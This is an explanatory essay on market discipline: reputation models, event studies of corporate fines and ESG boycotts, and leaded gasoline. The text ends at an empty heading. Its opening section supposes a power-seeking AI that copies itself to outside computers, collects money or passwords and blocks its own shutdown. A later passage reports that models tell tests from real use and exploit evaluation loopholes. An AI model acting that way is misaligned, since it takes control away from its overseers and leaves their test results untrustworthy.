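# Harm to Customers, Harm to Third Parties and the Limits of Market Discipline on AI

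## Who bears a product's harm, and how buyers punish sellers

Market discipline is the pressure that counterparties put on a company by leaving it or demanding better terms, without an order from a court or regulator. A counterparty is anyone the company does business with, including customers, suppliers, employees, lenders and investors. This pressure accounts for much of the ordinary honesty in business. A restaurant owner, for example, has a reason to buy safe fish because he knows he will lose regulars who get food poisoning.

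People who think the dangers of AI are overstated sometimes appeal to the same pressure. They argue that a dangerous AI system would be a bad product that nobody would want to buy, so companies would either fix it or not release it. Whether the market would keep such a system out depends on whom it would harm, how soon the harm would show, and whether the victims are also the people who pay for it.

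A misaligned AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend. A power-seeking AI gains or keeps power over people in ways its designers did not intend, as a means to its goals. It might copy itself to computers that its owner does not control, collect money or passwords, or stop its operators from switching it off. It could do this without valuing power for its own sake, because resources and a disabled off switch help with almost any goal. Buyers have reason to reject an accounting program with a bug that gives them the wrong totals, but they might not reject a power-seeking system that does the accounts perfectly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that companies could have reasons to deploy such systems anyway.

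### Payers, users and everyone else

The customer pays the company for the product, and the user uses it. When a parent buys a bicycle for a child, the parent is the customer and the child is the user. A commercial radio station's customers are the advertisers who buy airtime, while its listeners are users who pay it nothing. A third party neither buys nor uses the product but can still be harmed by it, like a neighbor woken by a leaf blower. Third parties also include people who are not yet born.

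When a new kettle leaks and scalds its buyer, the harm is customer-borne. It falls on the paying customer, who can stop buying from the seller or pay less. When a gardener uses a leaf blower, the noise the neighbor hears is an externality, a harm that falls on a third party and is not reflected in the price the buyer and seller agree on.

Harms also differ in how easy they are to see. A latent harm appears only long after the exposure that caused it, as when a sunbed customer develops skin cancer decades later. A diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that few of them notice it or can trace it to its source. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou gave factory smoke as an example of a loss that the factory is not charged for. He listed the damage to a town's buildings and vegetables, and the extra clothes washing, room cleaning and lamplight, which were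 a small expense for each household. A harm can be both latent and borne by the customer, as the sunbed's is.

### How repeat purchase keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when customers can hold a seller to its promises without help from the courts. They assume that the seller's managers want only money and place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers know which company made the product, choose freely whom to buy from, and all learn at no cost if the company cheats one of them. But they cannot check the product's quality before they pay, such as how quiet a motor is or how well a dye holds its color.

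Suppose the company ships a cheap version at the price of the good one. It pockets the difference in cost once, but by the next round of purchases everyone has heard, and nobody pays it the higher price again. The paper's main result is that this threat may not be enough to prevent cheating. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good version, the company earns nothing on future sales and loses nothing when they stop, so it cheats. Buyers who see this coming refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality, and the good version disappears from the market.

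A price above cost solves this problem because a company that cheats loses the premium on its future sales. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money". Honesty is more profitable when the present value of all future premiums exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

The economist Carl Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, wrote the condition in a form that is easy to use; the journal version followed as Shapiro (1983), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. Let p be the price, c the cost of the good version, c₀ the cost of the cheap version, and r the interest rate over one purchase period. An honest seller earns p − c now and in every later period, which is worth (p − c) × (1 + r)/r today. A cheat earns p − c₀ once. Honesty pays when

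(p − c) × (1 + r)/r ≥ p − c₀

which rearranges to

p ≥ c + r × (c − c₀).

In words, the premium must at least equal the interest on the money that cheating would save.

Suppose a company sells detergent to commercial laundries, one drum a year to each. A proper drum costs $100 to make. A cheap one costs $60 and looks the same, but it rots the linen, which costs the laundry $80. The interest rate is 5 percent a year, so a constant annual profit starting now is worth 21 times that amount today.

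- At a price of $100, the honest company earns nothing and the cheat earns $40. The company cheats.
- At $102, honesty brings in $2 a year, worth $42 today, and cheating brings in $42 once. The two come out even.
- At $105, honesty is worth $105 and cheating $45. The company makes the proper drum.

The company's calculation doesn't include the $80 of ruined linen, which matters only because it makes the laundry leave. At a price of $105, losing the laundry costs the company at most $105 in future profit, whether the damage to the linen was $80 or $8,000.

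The premium attracts new companies, which compete for it by spending on signs, shopfronts and advertising until the profit is gone. Klein and Leffler liken this spending to collateral, because a company that cheats cannot sell its ruined name. As a sign that buyers do pay for such assurance, they cite figures from 1978 in which unbranded aspirin had 7 percent of the ordinary market but only 1 percent of the market for children's aspirin, where buyers have more to lose from a bad pill. The figures fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, since worried parents may simply be easier to sway with advertising.

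The arrangement also fails if buyers and seller both know the date of the company's last sale. The company will cheat on that sale, and buyers will expect this and pay only for minimum quality. With no later premium to protect, the company will also cheat on the sale before it, and the same reasoning removes the premium from every earlier sale. If nobody knows the date for certain, the premium can survive.

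### The same harm, on someone else

In another version of the example, the cheap drum cleans the linen well, but the laundry rinses the detergent into a river, where it kills $80 worth of fish that a village downstream would have caught. The damage is the same size as before, but the laundry has no complaint and orders again next year. The company therefore sells the cheap drum at $105 and earns $45 a year, starting this year. Those profits are worth $945 today, compared with $105 from making the proper drum.

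The two figures remain $945 and $105 if the example leaves out the fish or if the damage rises to $8,000.

A higher premium would not help either. It adds the same amount each year to the profit on either drum, so the cheap drum always stays $40 more profitable. Competition makes matters worse, because a rival who also makes the cheap drum can sell it for little more than $60. The laundries have no reason of their own to refuse it and save about $40 each by switching, so they end up punishing the careful seller by leaving the company that kept making the proper drum.

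All this assumes that laundries care only about their linen. Some buyers do care about rivers, and employees or lenders may leave a company on principle. Economists have used share prices to try to measure how much this costs a company. There is still a reason to expect weaker pressure over harm to third parties. When a laundry pays $40 more for sound linen, it gets the benefit itself, but when it pays $40 more to protect the fish, the village gets the benefit.

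### What buyers need before they can punish

Buyers can punish a seller if they bear the harm, notice it, trace it to the seller, and have an alternative. At least one of these conditions is missing in the cases of leaded gasoline, asbestos, social media, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's diesel fraud.

The detergent in the river violates the condition that buyers bear the harm. Leaded gasoline did too, because car exhaust put lead into air that people breathed whether or not they owned a car.

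Buyers may be slow or unreliable at detecting quality, and Shapiro showed that this works like a higher interest rate. If buyers take n periods to discover the quality, (1 + r)ⁿ − 1 replaces r in the condition. If they miss the truth with probability γ in any one period, r/(1 − γ) replaces r. Safety features are his example of a trait that buyers find hard to judge even after purchase. Under these formulas, the price needed to keep the maker of the linen-rotting detergent honest rises quickly as detection becomes slower or less reliable.

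| When laundries learn that the detergent rots linen | Lowest price at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| By the next order | $102 |
| With a one-in-ten chance each year | $120 |
| After 20 years | $166 |
| After 40 years | $342 |
| Never | No price is high enough |

A laundry is unlikely to pay $342 for a drum that costs $100 to make. Klein and Leffler recognize that nobody makes the good version when the premium needed is more than the extra quality is worth to buyers. A product like asbestos has this problem because it can take decades to make people ill. The poisoned river also belongs in the bottom row, because a harm to someone else affects the company in the same way as a defect that its customers never discover. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro 1982) found that reputation works imperfectly even under better conditions, since it rewards good quality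 only after a delay.

Buyers may fail to notice problems with AI for a newer reason. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A customer who tries a system for a week is probably less able than those testers to detect them.

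Tracing harm to the seller is harder when many companies sell the same thing. Klein and Leffler assume that every buyer knows who made the product. Otherwise, they note, a company that sells bad quality spreads the loss of future sales over its whole industry and bears only a fraction of it. Diffuse harms almost by definition spread the loss in this way. A townsman with soot on his washing could not tell which chimney it came from, and if he switched to another factory's goods, he might be rewarding the worse polluter.

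Buyers also need an alternative to switch to. If every rival's product has the same fault, or if leaving means losing something they cannot take with them, angry customers may complain but stay. For example, a person who is unhappy with a social network may stay because their friends are all on it. That person usually doesn't pay to use the network either, so they have no payments to withhold.

### Taxes, damages and bargains

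The usual remedy for an externality is to make the seller pay for the harm. Pigou saw that the company and the laundry could not solve the problem by rewriting their contract, because the injured villagers are not party to it, and that the state could step in with "bounties and taxes". A tax of $80 on each cheap drum raises its cost from $60 to $140, so the company switches to the proper drum at $100. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, has the same effect if the villagers can sue and win. But if the company thinks it has less than an even chance of paying the $80, the cheap drum still has the lower expected cost. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that economists were treating the harm as if it ran in only one direction. Keeping cattle off a farmer's crops means less meat for the cattle-raiser, just as letting them wander means less grain for the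 farmer, and the two can bargain over it. If a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops, a cattle-raiser who keeps it either pays $3 in damages, if the law makes him liable, or gives up the $3 the farmer would pay him to keep only two. The herd is therefore the same size whichever of them the law favors. By the same reasoning, the villagers could pay the detergent company between $40 and $80 a drum to make the proper kind, and both sides would gain. But Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, agree on terms, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, and when smoke drifts over a whole town, doing so can cost more than the bargain is worth. He thought economists overrated regulation but allowed that it could do better than the market where a harm affects so many people. Bargaining is harder still when the harm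 is latent, since the people with most reason to pay for a safer product may not know it yet, or may not have been born.

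## What share prices and sales show when companies are caught

The laundry and river examples lead to a prediction that economists can check. A company caught ruining its customers' linen should lose a good deal of future business as well as its fine, while a company caught killing a village's fish should lose little beyond the fine.

Lost business is hard to observe directly, because most of it lies in the future and accounts don't record orders that were never placed. Share prices offer an indirect measure because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn. The fall in price when news of wrongdoing breaks therefore includes investors' estimates of future fines and lost customers.

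### How an event study works

A share can fall on the day of a scandal simply because the whole market fell. An event study takes that part out. The economist collects about a year of daily prices from before the news and uses them to estimate how the share normally moves:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market does not move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

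Suppose a bank worth £10 billion has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. On the day a regulator fines it, the market rises 0.5 percent, so the bank's share price should rise 0.6 percent. If the share price instead falls 1 percent, the abnormal return is −1.6 percent, a loss of £160 million in market value. Since one bank's share price might fall that day for an unrelated reason, economists average over many companies. They usually also add up the abnormal returns for a few days around the announcement, to catch leaks and slow reactions.

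To find the reputational loss, they subtract what the law takes:

reputational loss = fall in market value − fines − compensation

If the regulator fined the bank £20 million and ordered it to pay customers £30 million, the reputational loss is the remaining £110 million. In Klein and Leffler's terms, this is what investors think the bank's lost premium is worth. Customers may leave or want a lower price, and lenders may charge more. Because the figure is a remainder, it also includes any other cost the economist failed to subtract.

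The subtraction is especially difficult in the United States, where bad news about a company tends to come out in stages over several years. A rumor may be followed by an investigation, charges, a settlement and shareholder lawsuits. On the first day investors can only guess at the final bill, and they may guess wrong.

### Forty announcements in Britain

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied a setting without this problem. Until early 2011, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange normally disclosed nothing about an investigation until it was over, then published one statement with the facts, the fine and any compensation. Shareholder lawsuits were almost unknown in Britain, so investors learned of the misconduct and the full legal penalty at the same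 time.

The two bodies published 341 enforcement statements between 2001 and January 2011, and 83 of them concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. Armour and colleagues kept 40 of these 83. They dropped 28 because the news had become public beforehand, 7 because the statement gave no figure for compensation, 3 because the company had changed owners during the investigation, and 5 because other news about the company appeared within a day.

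In 26 of the 40 cases the victims were the company's own customers or investors. Most of these involved selling unsuitable financial products, advertising misleadingly or telling shareholders important news late. In the other 14 cases the victims were third parties, for example when a bank had weak checks against money laundering or failed to report its trades properly. Deutsche Bank appears in both groups. In 2004 the FSA fined one of its subsidiaries £190,000 for trading ahead of a client's order, which raised the price the client paid. In 2006 it fined the bank £6.4 million for trading in shares of the truck maker Scania in a way that moved their price while the bank was collecting investors' bids for them.

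| Average, as a percentage of market value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Compensation | −0.18 | 0 |
| Reputational loss | −2.31 | +0.43 (not significant) |

The companies that harmed third parties paid larger fines relative to their size, but their shares didn't fall. Shares of the companies that harmed customers or investors fell by several times the legal penalty and did not recover in the following ten days. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had dropped, bringing the sample to 80, the loss for the customer and investor group shrank to 1.32 percent, and the change for the third-party group stayed close to zero.

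They estimate that the average reputational loss across all 40 cases was 1.41 percent of market value. That is about nine times the average fine (0.15 percent), but only about five times fines and compensation combined. The gap between the two groups narrows from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points after they allow for each company's size, its industry, the size of the payment and whether the case came after the start of the financial crisis, but it is still statistically significant.

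The remainder might reflect lost profits rather than a damaged reputation, because a company ordered to stop overselling bad mortgage products loses the profit it made on them. To test this, Armour and colleagues compared misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with misconduct that did not, such as poor protection of customers' data. The reputational loss was about the same for both.

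The third-party result deserves less confidence than the customer result. With only 14 cases, the published statistics are compatible with a true average anywhere from a fall of about 2 percent to a rise of about 2.5 percent. The harms were also mild, since half of them were failures to report transactions correctly, and few customers would leave a bank over such failures. Armour and colleagues suggest that the small rise may reflect investors' relief that the regulator had not found something worse, such as mistreatment of customers. The studies of pollution address whether buyers and investors would ignore a serious harm to third parties.

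### Fraud and pollution in the United States

The American studies cover more companies and heavier harms, although the dates are less precise. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found in 1985 that shareholders lost more from product recalls than the recalls themselves cost. In 1993, Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott studied companies that had defrauded the people they did business with. They found that more than 90 percent of the companies' losses were reputational, and only a small part came from fines and other court-imposed costs. In a 1999 study of corporate crime, Cindy Alexander examined whether customers contributed to such losses and found that some had ended their contracts.

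Deceived investors react in much the same way. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied companies that had published false accounts. Part of the fall in these companies' share prices only reversed the rise caused by the false figures, so the researchers subtracted that part as well as the legal penalties. The loss from damaged reputation still made up two-thirds of the total fall and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

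Pollution gives a different result. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) explains that this is because the people a polluter harms are usually not its customers, as in the case of the poisoned river.

They also gave reasons to expect the opposite. A customer may suspect that a company willing to falsify its pollution records will cut corners on its products too. A waste company with a bad record may struggle to find a town that will accept its next incinerator.

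Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell by 1.00 percent on average when the press first reported a violation. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, the fall was 1.69 percent when the first report was of an allegation and 1.58 percent when it was of formal charges. For the 148 cases with a documented penalty, legal costs averaged 2.26 percent of the company's market value, while shares fell by an average of only 0.62 percent. The usual method of estimating reputational loss, which subtracts legal costs from the fall in market value, therefore shows no loss on average in these cases.

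Companies could lose less in market value than they had to pay if investors expected part of the bill before newspapers reported the case, or did not realize how much the clean-up would cost. Clean-up cost about seven times the fine or damage award on average. Karpoff and colleagues therefore also examined the cases excluding those that first reached the press at settlement. The reputational part was then about a fifth of the fall in market value, too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the fall depended on the size of the eventual fine or damage award, but not on the kind of harm or who had brought the case.

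Kari Jones and Paul Rubin also found no loss of reputation in their 2001 study of 73 harmful environmental events. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the 2005 result for the original period and found that reputational losses were also insignificant for more recent violations. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them, and the falls in share prices had become smaller too. If legal penalties account for nearly all of the punishment polluters face, that punishment is weaker now than it was in the 1980s and 1990s.

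Economists who study punishment generally hold that an offender's expected total loss, from legal penalties and lost business together, should equal the harm done. A company that cheats its customers loses much of that amount in business, but a polluter does not, so the polluter's fine has to be higher for the same amount of harm. Proposals put to the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, would have set higher fines for environmental crimes than for other business crimes, but as of 1999 the Commission had adopted none of them. In the 1999 study's sample of 283 cases from 1980 to 1991, the median fine or damage award was $600,000 and the average was $9.43 million. Karpoff and colleagues could explain very little of why one company paid more than another, so a manager deciding whether to dump waste would have had trouble predicting the penalty.

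### What shoppers do after a scandal

Share prices reflect only what investors expect buyers to do. For groceries and household goods, researchers can see what buyers actually do, because the market-research company NielsenIQ collects checkout data from tens of thousands of American stores. Several teams have matched these data with RepRisk, a database that sorts news reports of corporate misconduct into environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. For example, it classes pollution as environmental and human-rights abuse as social.

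Two of these studies find that shoppers do punish companies for harm to other people. *How Does ESG Shape Consumption* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared sales of products from companies in a scandal with sales of other products that the same households bought at the same time, and found that the affected products sold 5 to 10 percent less. Chicago Booth Review's *Scandals Reveal How Much Consumers Really Care about ESG* reports that the study covered almost 150 million purchases between 2008 and 2019 and more than 1,600 scandals, and that the fall lasted at least six months. Sales dropped most noticeably after news of corruption and of discrimination, including discrimination against employees. A later summary, *How does ESG shape consumption* (Houston, Shan and colleagues, 2024), adds that prices adjusted one to two months after quantities did. This fits a loss of demand, since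 a company that had only cut production would not have needed to lower its prices. The reaction was strongest among wealthy millennials and in counties that lean Democratic, and weakest among equally wealthy baby boomers.

Meier, Servaes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Care About ESG*, used sales of individual barcodes from 2008 to 2019. They paired each product whose maker had negative environmental or social news with a similar product that had about the same sales growth and whose maker had no such news. After the news, the affected product sold about 10 percent less than its pair and stayed below it for the six months studied. A separate, stricter test counted each additional news story and ignored any decline that lasted longer than the calendar year. In that test, each story reduced monthly sales by about 1.1 percent. Sales fell only after the stories, which makes it less likely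 that the companies were already in decline.

Most of that 1.1 percent came from a drop in the number of stores that sold the product at all. Sales per store fell by less than 0.2 percent. Meier and colleagues attribute the loss to shoppers, but a store with no sales may have stopped stocking the product. A supermarket chain is also a counterparty, so either way the company lost business without a court order.

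In a third study, by contrast, Hans Christensen and three co-authors found no consistent change in sales after 2,439 social incidents between 2012 and 2019 that RepRisk had rated severe or highly severe. They describe the study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On Corporate Social Issues, U.S. Consumers Do Not Put Their Money Where ...*. They then narrowed the sample to 402 incidents with strongly negative press, and from those to 76 that also drew an unusual amount of coverage, about 3 percent of the original sample. After these 76 incidents, the brand's weekly sales fell by 5.8 percent for four weeks. The researchers doubt that consumers can do much to discipline companies.

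### Why the results differ

Publicity explains a good part of the disagreement. Shoppers can't avoid a company's products if they have never heard of the company or don't know which products it makes. Meier and colleagues studied only companies listed in the United States, most of them large and well known. The average company in Christensen's sample was small, private and based abroad, so an American shopper would have had little chance of connecting a factory scandal with a product in a shop. Many buyers in Christensen's sample therefore probably did not meet Klein and Leffler's condition that buyers know who made the product.

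Companies can also influence publicity by advertising their good deeds. When Meier and colleagues split a company's environmental and social record into its strengths and its failings, sales rose with the strengths, and rose more for companies that advertised heavily. Sales did not respond reliably to the failings. A worsening record reduced sales mainly when negative press coverage increased at the same time.

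The type of product also matters. A shopper who disapproves of one brand of shampoo can pick up another from the same shelf at about the same price. But many of the polluters in the share-price studies sold chemicals, fuel or materials to other businesses, whose purchasing managers have contracts to keep and costs to control. Meier and colleagues warn against applying their results to sales between businesses. They mention one study in which corporate customers pushed their suppliers to behave better, although the improvements helped only the customers.

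Part of the remaining gap arises because a share price reflects all of a company's future profits, and a few bad months are a small part of them. Suppose a company sells $1 billion of groceries a year, makes $100 million in profit, has a market value of $2 billion and loses 30 cents of pre-tax profit on every dollar of lost sales.

- If sales fall 5.8 percent for four weeks, it loses about $1.3 million, or less than 0.1 percent of its market value.
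- If sales fall 10 percent for six months, it loses $15 million, or 0.75 percent of its market value.
- If sales fall 10 percent forever, it loses $30 million a year, or roughly 30 percent of its market value.

An event study could easily miss either of the first two losses among ordinary share-price movements, but it could hardly miss the third. The share-price and sales results are therefore compatible if boycotts are real but temporary. However, *Consumers Reactions to Corporate ESG Performance*, a study of store visits, concludes that the fall is permanent, because visits did not recover. If permanent falls were typical for polluters, the pollution studies should have found large reputational losses, unless investors failed to anticipate them.

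Meier and colleagues found that the share-price reaction to bad environmental or social news about a company predicted the later fall in its sales only when investors had already seen similar news about that company. Investors may underestimate how strongly customers will react to the first such news, and an event study would then understate the customers' reaction too.

Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Houston and colleagues found that worse scandals led to larger falls in sales, while Meier and colleagues found no significant difference between severe events and other negative news. Both teams used RepRisk's reports and NielsenIQ's data.

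### What both methods leave out

Event studies need a share price, so they leave out private companies, government bodies and many start-ups. The samples also become small when researchers require clean event dates, and an average over modest cases is a poor guide to a catastrophe such as BP's Deepwater Horizon spill or a fraud on the scale of Volkswagen's. The pollution sample includes only cases that one newspaper reported, so it probably overstates the penalties for ordinary violations, most of which get no national coverage.

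The remainder that economists call reputational loss can include other costs. When a regulator catches a polluter, the company may have to install filters or pay for proper disposal from then on, and investors will subtract that cost from the share price even if every customer stays. They may also expect lawsuits that never come. Counting these effects as reputational would mostly make reputational losses look bigger than they are, which makes the near-zero results for pollution more convincing. It also makes the result for fraud less certain, because some of the 90 percent that Karpoff and Lott attributed to reputation may be something else.

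Sales data can show that some shoppers bought less of a product, but not whether the company then changed what it did. Christensen and colleagues found that financial analysts lowered their long-term forecasts more often after the highly visible incidents, and suggest that analysts expected these companies to spend money on repairing the damage. That is a sign of pressure on the companies, but the victims may be no better off, since a company can spend the money on advertising.

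These studies cover only misconduct that was discovered. Investors and shoppers could react only after a regulator found it or a journalist wrote about it. A company whose product is doing harm that nobody has yet traced to it pays no fine and loses no customers for it, and does not appear in the data.

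## Leaded gasoline

Leaded gasoline went on sale in Ohio in 1923. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, there was no convincing evidence until 1979 that ordinary exposure to lead lowered children's intelligence. For those 56 years, the makers of the lead additive caused harm that hardly anyone had traced to them. By the 1980s the evidence was public and stations sold unleaded fuel beside leaded, but many drivers still bought leaded fuel.

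### What lead did for the driver

In a gasoline engine, a spark lights a compressed mixture of fuel and air, and the flame should spread through it smoothly. With poor fuel, part of the mixture explodes on its own before the flame arrives. These explosions, called knock, make a metallic rattle, reduce the engine's power and eventually damage it. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a small amount of tetraethyl lead to the fuel prevented knock.

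Octane measures a fuel's resistance to knock. Higher octane let carmakers build engines that compressed the mixture of fuel and air more and got more work out of each gallon. Refiners could also raise octane with extra processing or by blending in alcohol, but lead cost less. Lead was still the cheapest source of extra octane six decades later, according to *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared for its strictest limits on lead.

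The lead left the car in its exhaust. People breathed it in, and some of it settled as dust that got into food and onto children's hands. Lead has no known use in the body, and it interferes with blood production, the kidneys and the developing brain. Drivers benefited immediately, but the harm fell on everyone nearby, including the drivers themselves.

### The deaths of 1924

General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive tetraethyl lead under a brand name that left out the word "lead". That October, men making the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, because the concentrated liquid passes through the skin and lungs and reaches the brain. Five died within days and about 35 others went to hospital. Newspapers wrote about "looney gas", and New York City and several other places banned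 the fuel.

Ethyl stopped selling leaded gasoline in May 1925, while a committee appointed by the U.S. Surgeon General looked into the danger. The committee examined about 250 men in Ohio, some of whom worked with leaded fuel, and found no lead poisoning that it could blame on the gasoline. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed that year. The committee also warned that longer use might reveal slower and less obvious disease, and it urged the government to keep studying the question. The government largely left that work to the industry.

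The harm to workers was obvious, and so was its cause, because it appeared within days among men who worked in one building and handled the same liquid. Health officials and newspapers reacted before buyers had much chance to, and the companies responded by enclosing the machinery and handling the additive more carefully. These changes protected the people who made and mixed the additive, but cars still emitted the lead in their exhaust.

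### Kehoe's standard of proof

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist, was Ethyl's medical adviser and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati funded by the companies behind leaded gasoline. At a conference the Surgeon General held in 1925, he said the industry would give up the additive if anyone showed with facts that it was dangerous, but not on the basis of opinions. This position, which became known as the Kehoe rule, put the burden of proof on the critics. For about forty years, most of the people with the money and equipment to gather the facts worked for the industry.

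Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in every human body, that the body excretes ordinary amounts, and that poisoning starts only above about 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood (µg/dL). As evidence that lead was natural, he pointed to farmers in rural Mexico who lived far from cars and still had lead in their urine. But the farmers ate from lead-glazed dishes, so they were not an unexposed comparison group.

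Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead to date the Earth, attacked the first part of the argument. To measure traces of lead in rocks, he had to build an unusually clean laboratory, and he noticed that outside lead contaminated almost everything he touched. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had confused typical levels of lead with natural ones, and that Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount. Patterson and his colleagues then measured lead in old layers of Greenland ice and found that it had risen with industry, most steeply after 1940. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimate of 0.016 µg/dL for preindustrial blood lead. Between 1976 and 1980, 99.8 percent of young American children had blood lead above 5 µg/dL.

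Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, challenged the idea that lead was harmless below a threshold. He collected baby teeth, which store lead, from schoolchildren near Boston who had no symptoms of poisoning. As *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children in New York counties* recounts, the children with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ tests and on measures of language processing and classroom behavior. Later studies in many places found the same. In 1991, two psychologists who had testified for the lead industry accused Needleman of scientific misconduct, and a university panel cleared him the next year.

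Officials lowered the blood lead level at which they considered a child overexposed from 60 µg/dL before 1970 to 40 in 1971, 30 in 1978, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) lists these steps and reports IQ losses even below 7.5 µg/dL, with no sign of a safe threshold. Each reduction came after millions of children had already exceeded the new limit. In practice, the Kehoe rule meant that the public had to absorb lead for long enough to produce proof of harm.

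### Catalytic converters and the court

In 1970 Congress allowed the EPA to restrict a fuel additive if the exhaust "will endanger the public health" or if the additive damaged pollution-control equipment. Carmakers planned to meet new limits on exhaust gases with the catalytic converter, which uses metals such as platinum to turn unburned fuel and carbon monoxide into less harmful gases. Lead coats the metals and ruins them, so General Motors now needed unleaded fuel. It had invented the lead additive and, with Standard Oil, had sold Ethyl in 1962.

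In January 1973 the EPA required many stations to offer unleaded gasoline for cars with converters. In November it ordered refiners to cut the lead in all their gasoline over five years to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon, to protect health. A federal appeals court in Washington approved the main parts of the converter rule in 1974. Ethyl, DuPont, other additive makers and a refiners' association sued over the health rule, and a panel of the same court set it aside by two votes to one. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1975), which printed that decision, refiners claimed that reaching the same octane without lead would use more crude oil, which was scarce.

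In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reversed the panel by five votes to four. Ethyl had argued that the agency needed proof that gasoline lead had caused actual harm "in and of" itself, apart from the lead in food and old paint. The majority held that endangering people means threatening them with harm, even if the harm never happens, so a significant risk was enough. It also held that the graver the harm, the smaller the chance needed to justify a rule. Finally, it held that the agency could count gasoline lead as an addition to what people already absorbed from elsewhere, since lead from all sources mixes in the blood. About 90 percent of the lead in the air came from cars.

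American regulators found it easier to protect catalytic converters than public health because engineers could run leaded fuel through a converter and watch it fail, but nobody could run the same test on children. The judges described the converter question as well suited to factual proof. Much of the early fall in lead came from protecting converters. The industry kept fighting the health rules, and the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), an advocacy group, counts further attempts to reverse the phase-down in 1978, 1982 and 1985.

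### What drivers put in their tanks

Cars with converters had a narrow filler neck that only the slimmer unleaded nozzle would fit. Some owners widened it or poured leaded fuel in through a funnel, a practice known as misfueling. Federal law forbade gas stations and commercial fleets to misfuel but did not apply to people filling their own cars, although many states had their own laws.

EPA inspectors found misfueling in 13.5 percent of the vehicles they checked in 1982 and 15.5 percent in 1983. Almost 100 million vehicles on American roads needed unleaded fuel, so the 1983 rate implies that about 15 million were misfueled. Schwartz and colleagues thought the true number was higher because owners could refuse the inspection, and in some areas up to 44 percent did. The rate rose with vehicle age, from 1.6 percent of 1984 models to 25.9 percent of 1975 models. In newer cars, a ruined catalytic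 converter quadrupled carbon monoxide emissions and increased emissions of unburned fuel sixfold.

Drivers misfueled mostly to save money, though leaded regular also had slightly higher octane. Unleaded regular cost about 7 cents a gallon more. A car driven 10,000 miles a year at 20 miles to the gallon burned 500 gallons, so leaded fuel saved its owner $35 a year. Leaded fuel also corroded the exhaust system, fouled the spark plugs and dirtied the oil, which the EPA estimated cost about $17 a year, leaving a net saving of about $18.

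But unleaded regular cost less than 2 cents a gallon more to make. At a 2-cent gap, the owner would have saved only $10 at the pump by using leaded and lost $17 on maintenance. Schwartz and colleagues offer two explanations for why the actual price gap was wider. Stations may have advertised leaded regular at a low price to draw people in, or they may have charged more for unleaded because its buyers shopped around less. Either way, the sellers' pricing made misfueling the cheaper choice.

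### Costs and benefits of the phase-down

The EPA responded in 1985 by cutting the limit on lead in leaded gasoline from 1.10 grams a gallon to 0.50 that July and 0.10 in January 1986. Schwartz and colleagues estimated the stricter limit's costs and savings in its first full year, assuming it would end 80 percent of misfueling.

| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and remedial schooling | 600 |
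| Adults' high blood pressure, heart attacks, strokes and deaths | 5,897 |
| Less pollution from ruined converters | 222 |
| Lower maintenance costs for car owners | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra cost of refining | −608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |

Blood-pressure benefits make up three-quarters of the total, but the EPA decided not to rely on them because the studies behind them were so new. Without them, the net benefit is still $1.3 billion. The estimate for children counts only about $3,500 in treatment and extra teaching for each of the 172,000 children whom the rule would keep below 25 µg/dL. It puts no value on preventing lasting damage to a child's mind, or on any benefit to children who were already below that level.

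The two savings for car owners total $1.1 billion, well above the $608 million in extra refining costs. So even if lead had harmed nobody's health, motorists as a group would have saved money by giving it up.

### Counting the lost IQ points

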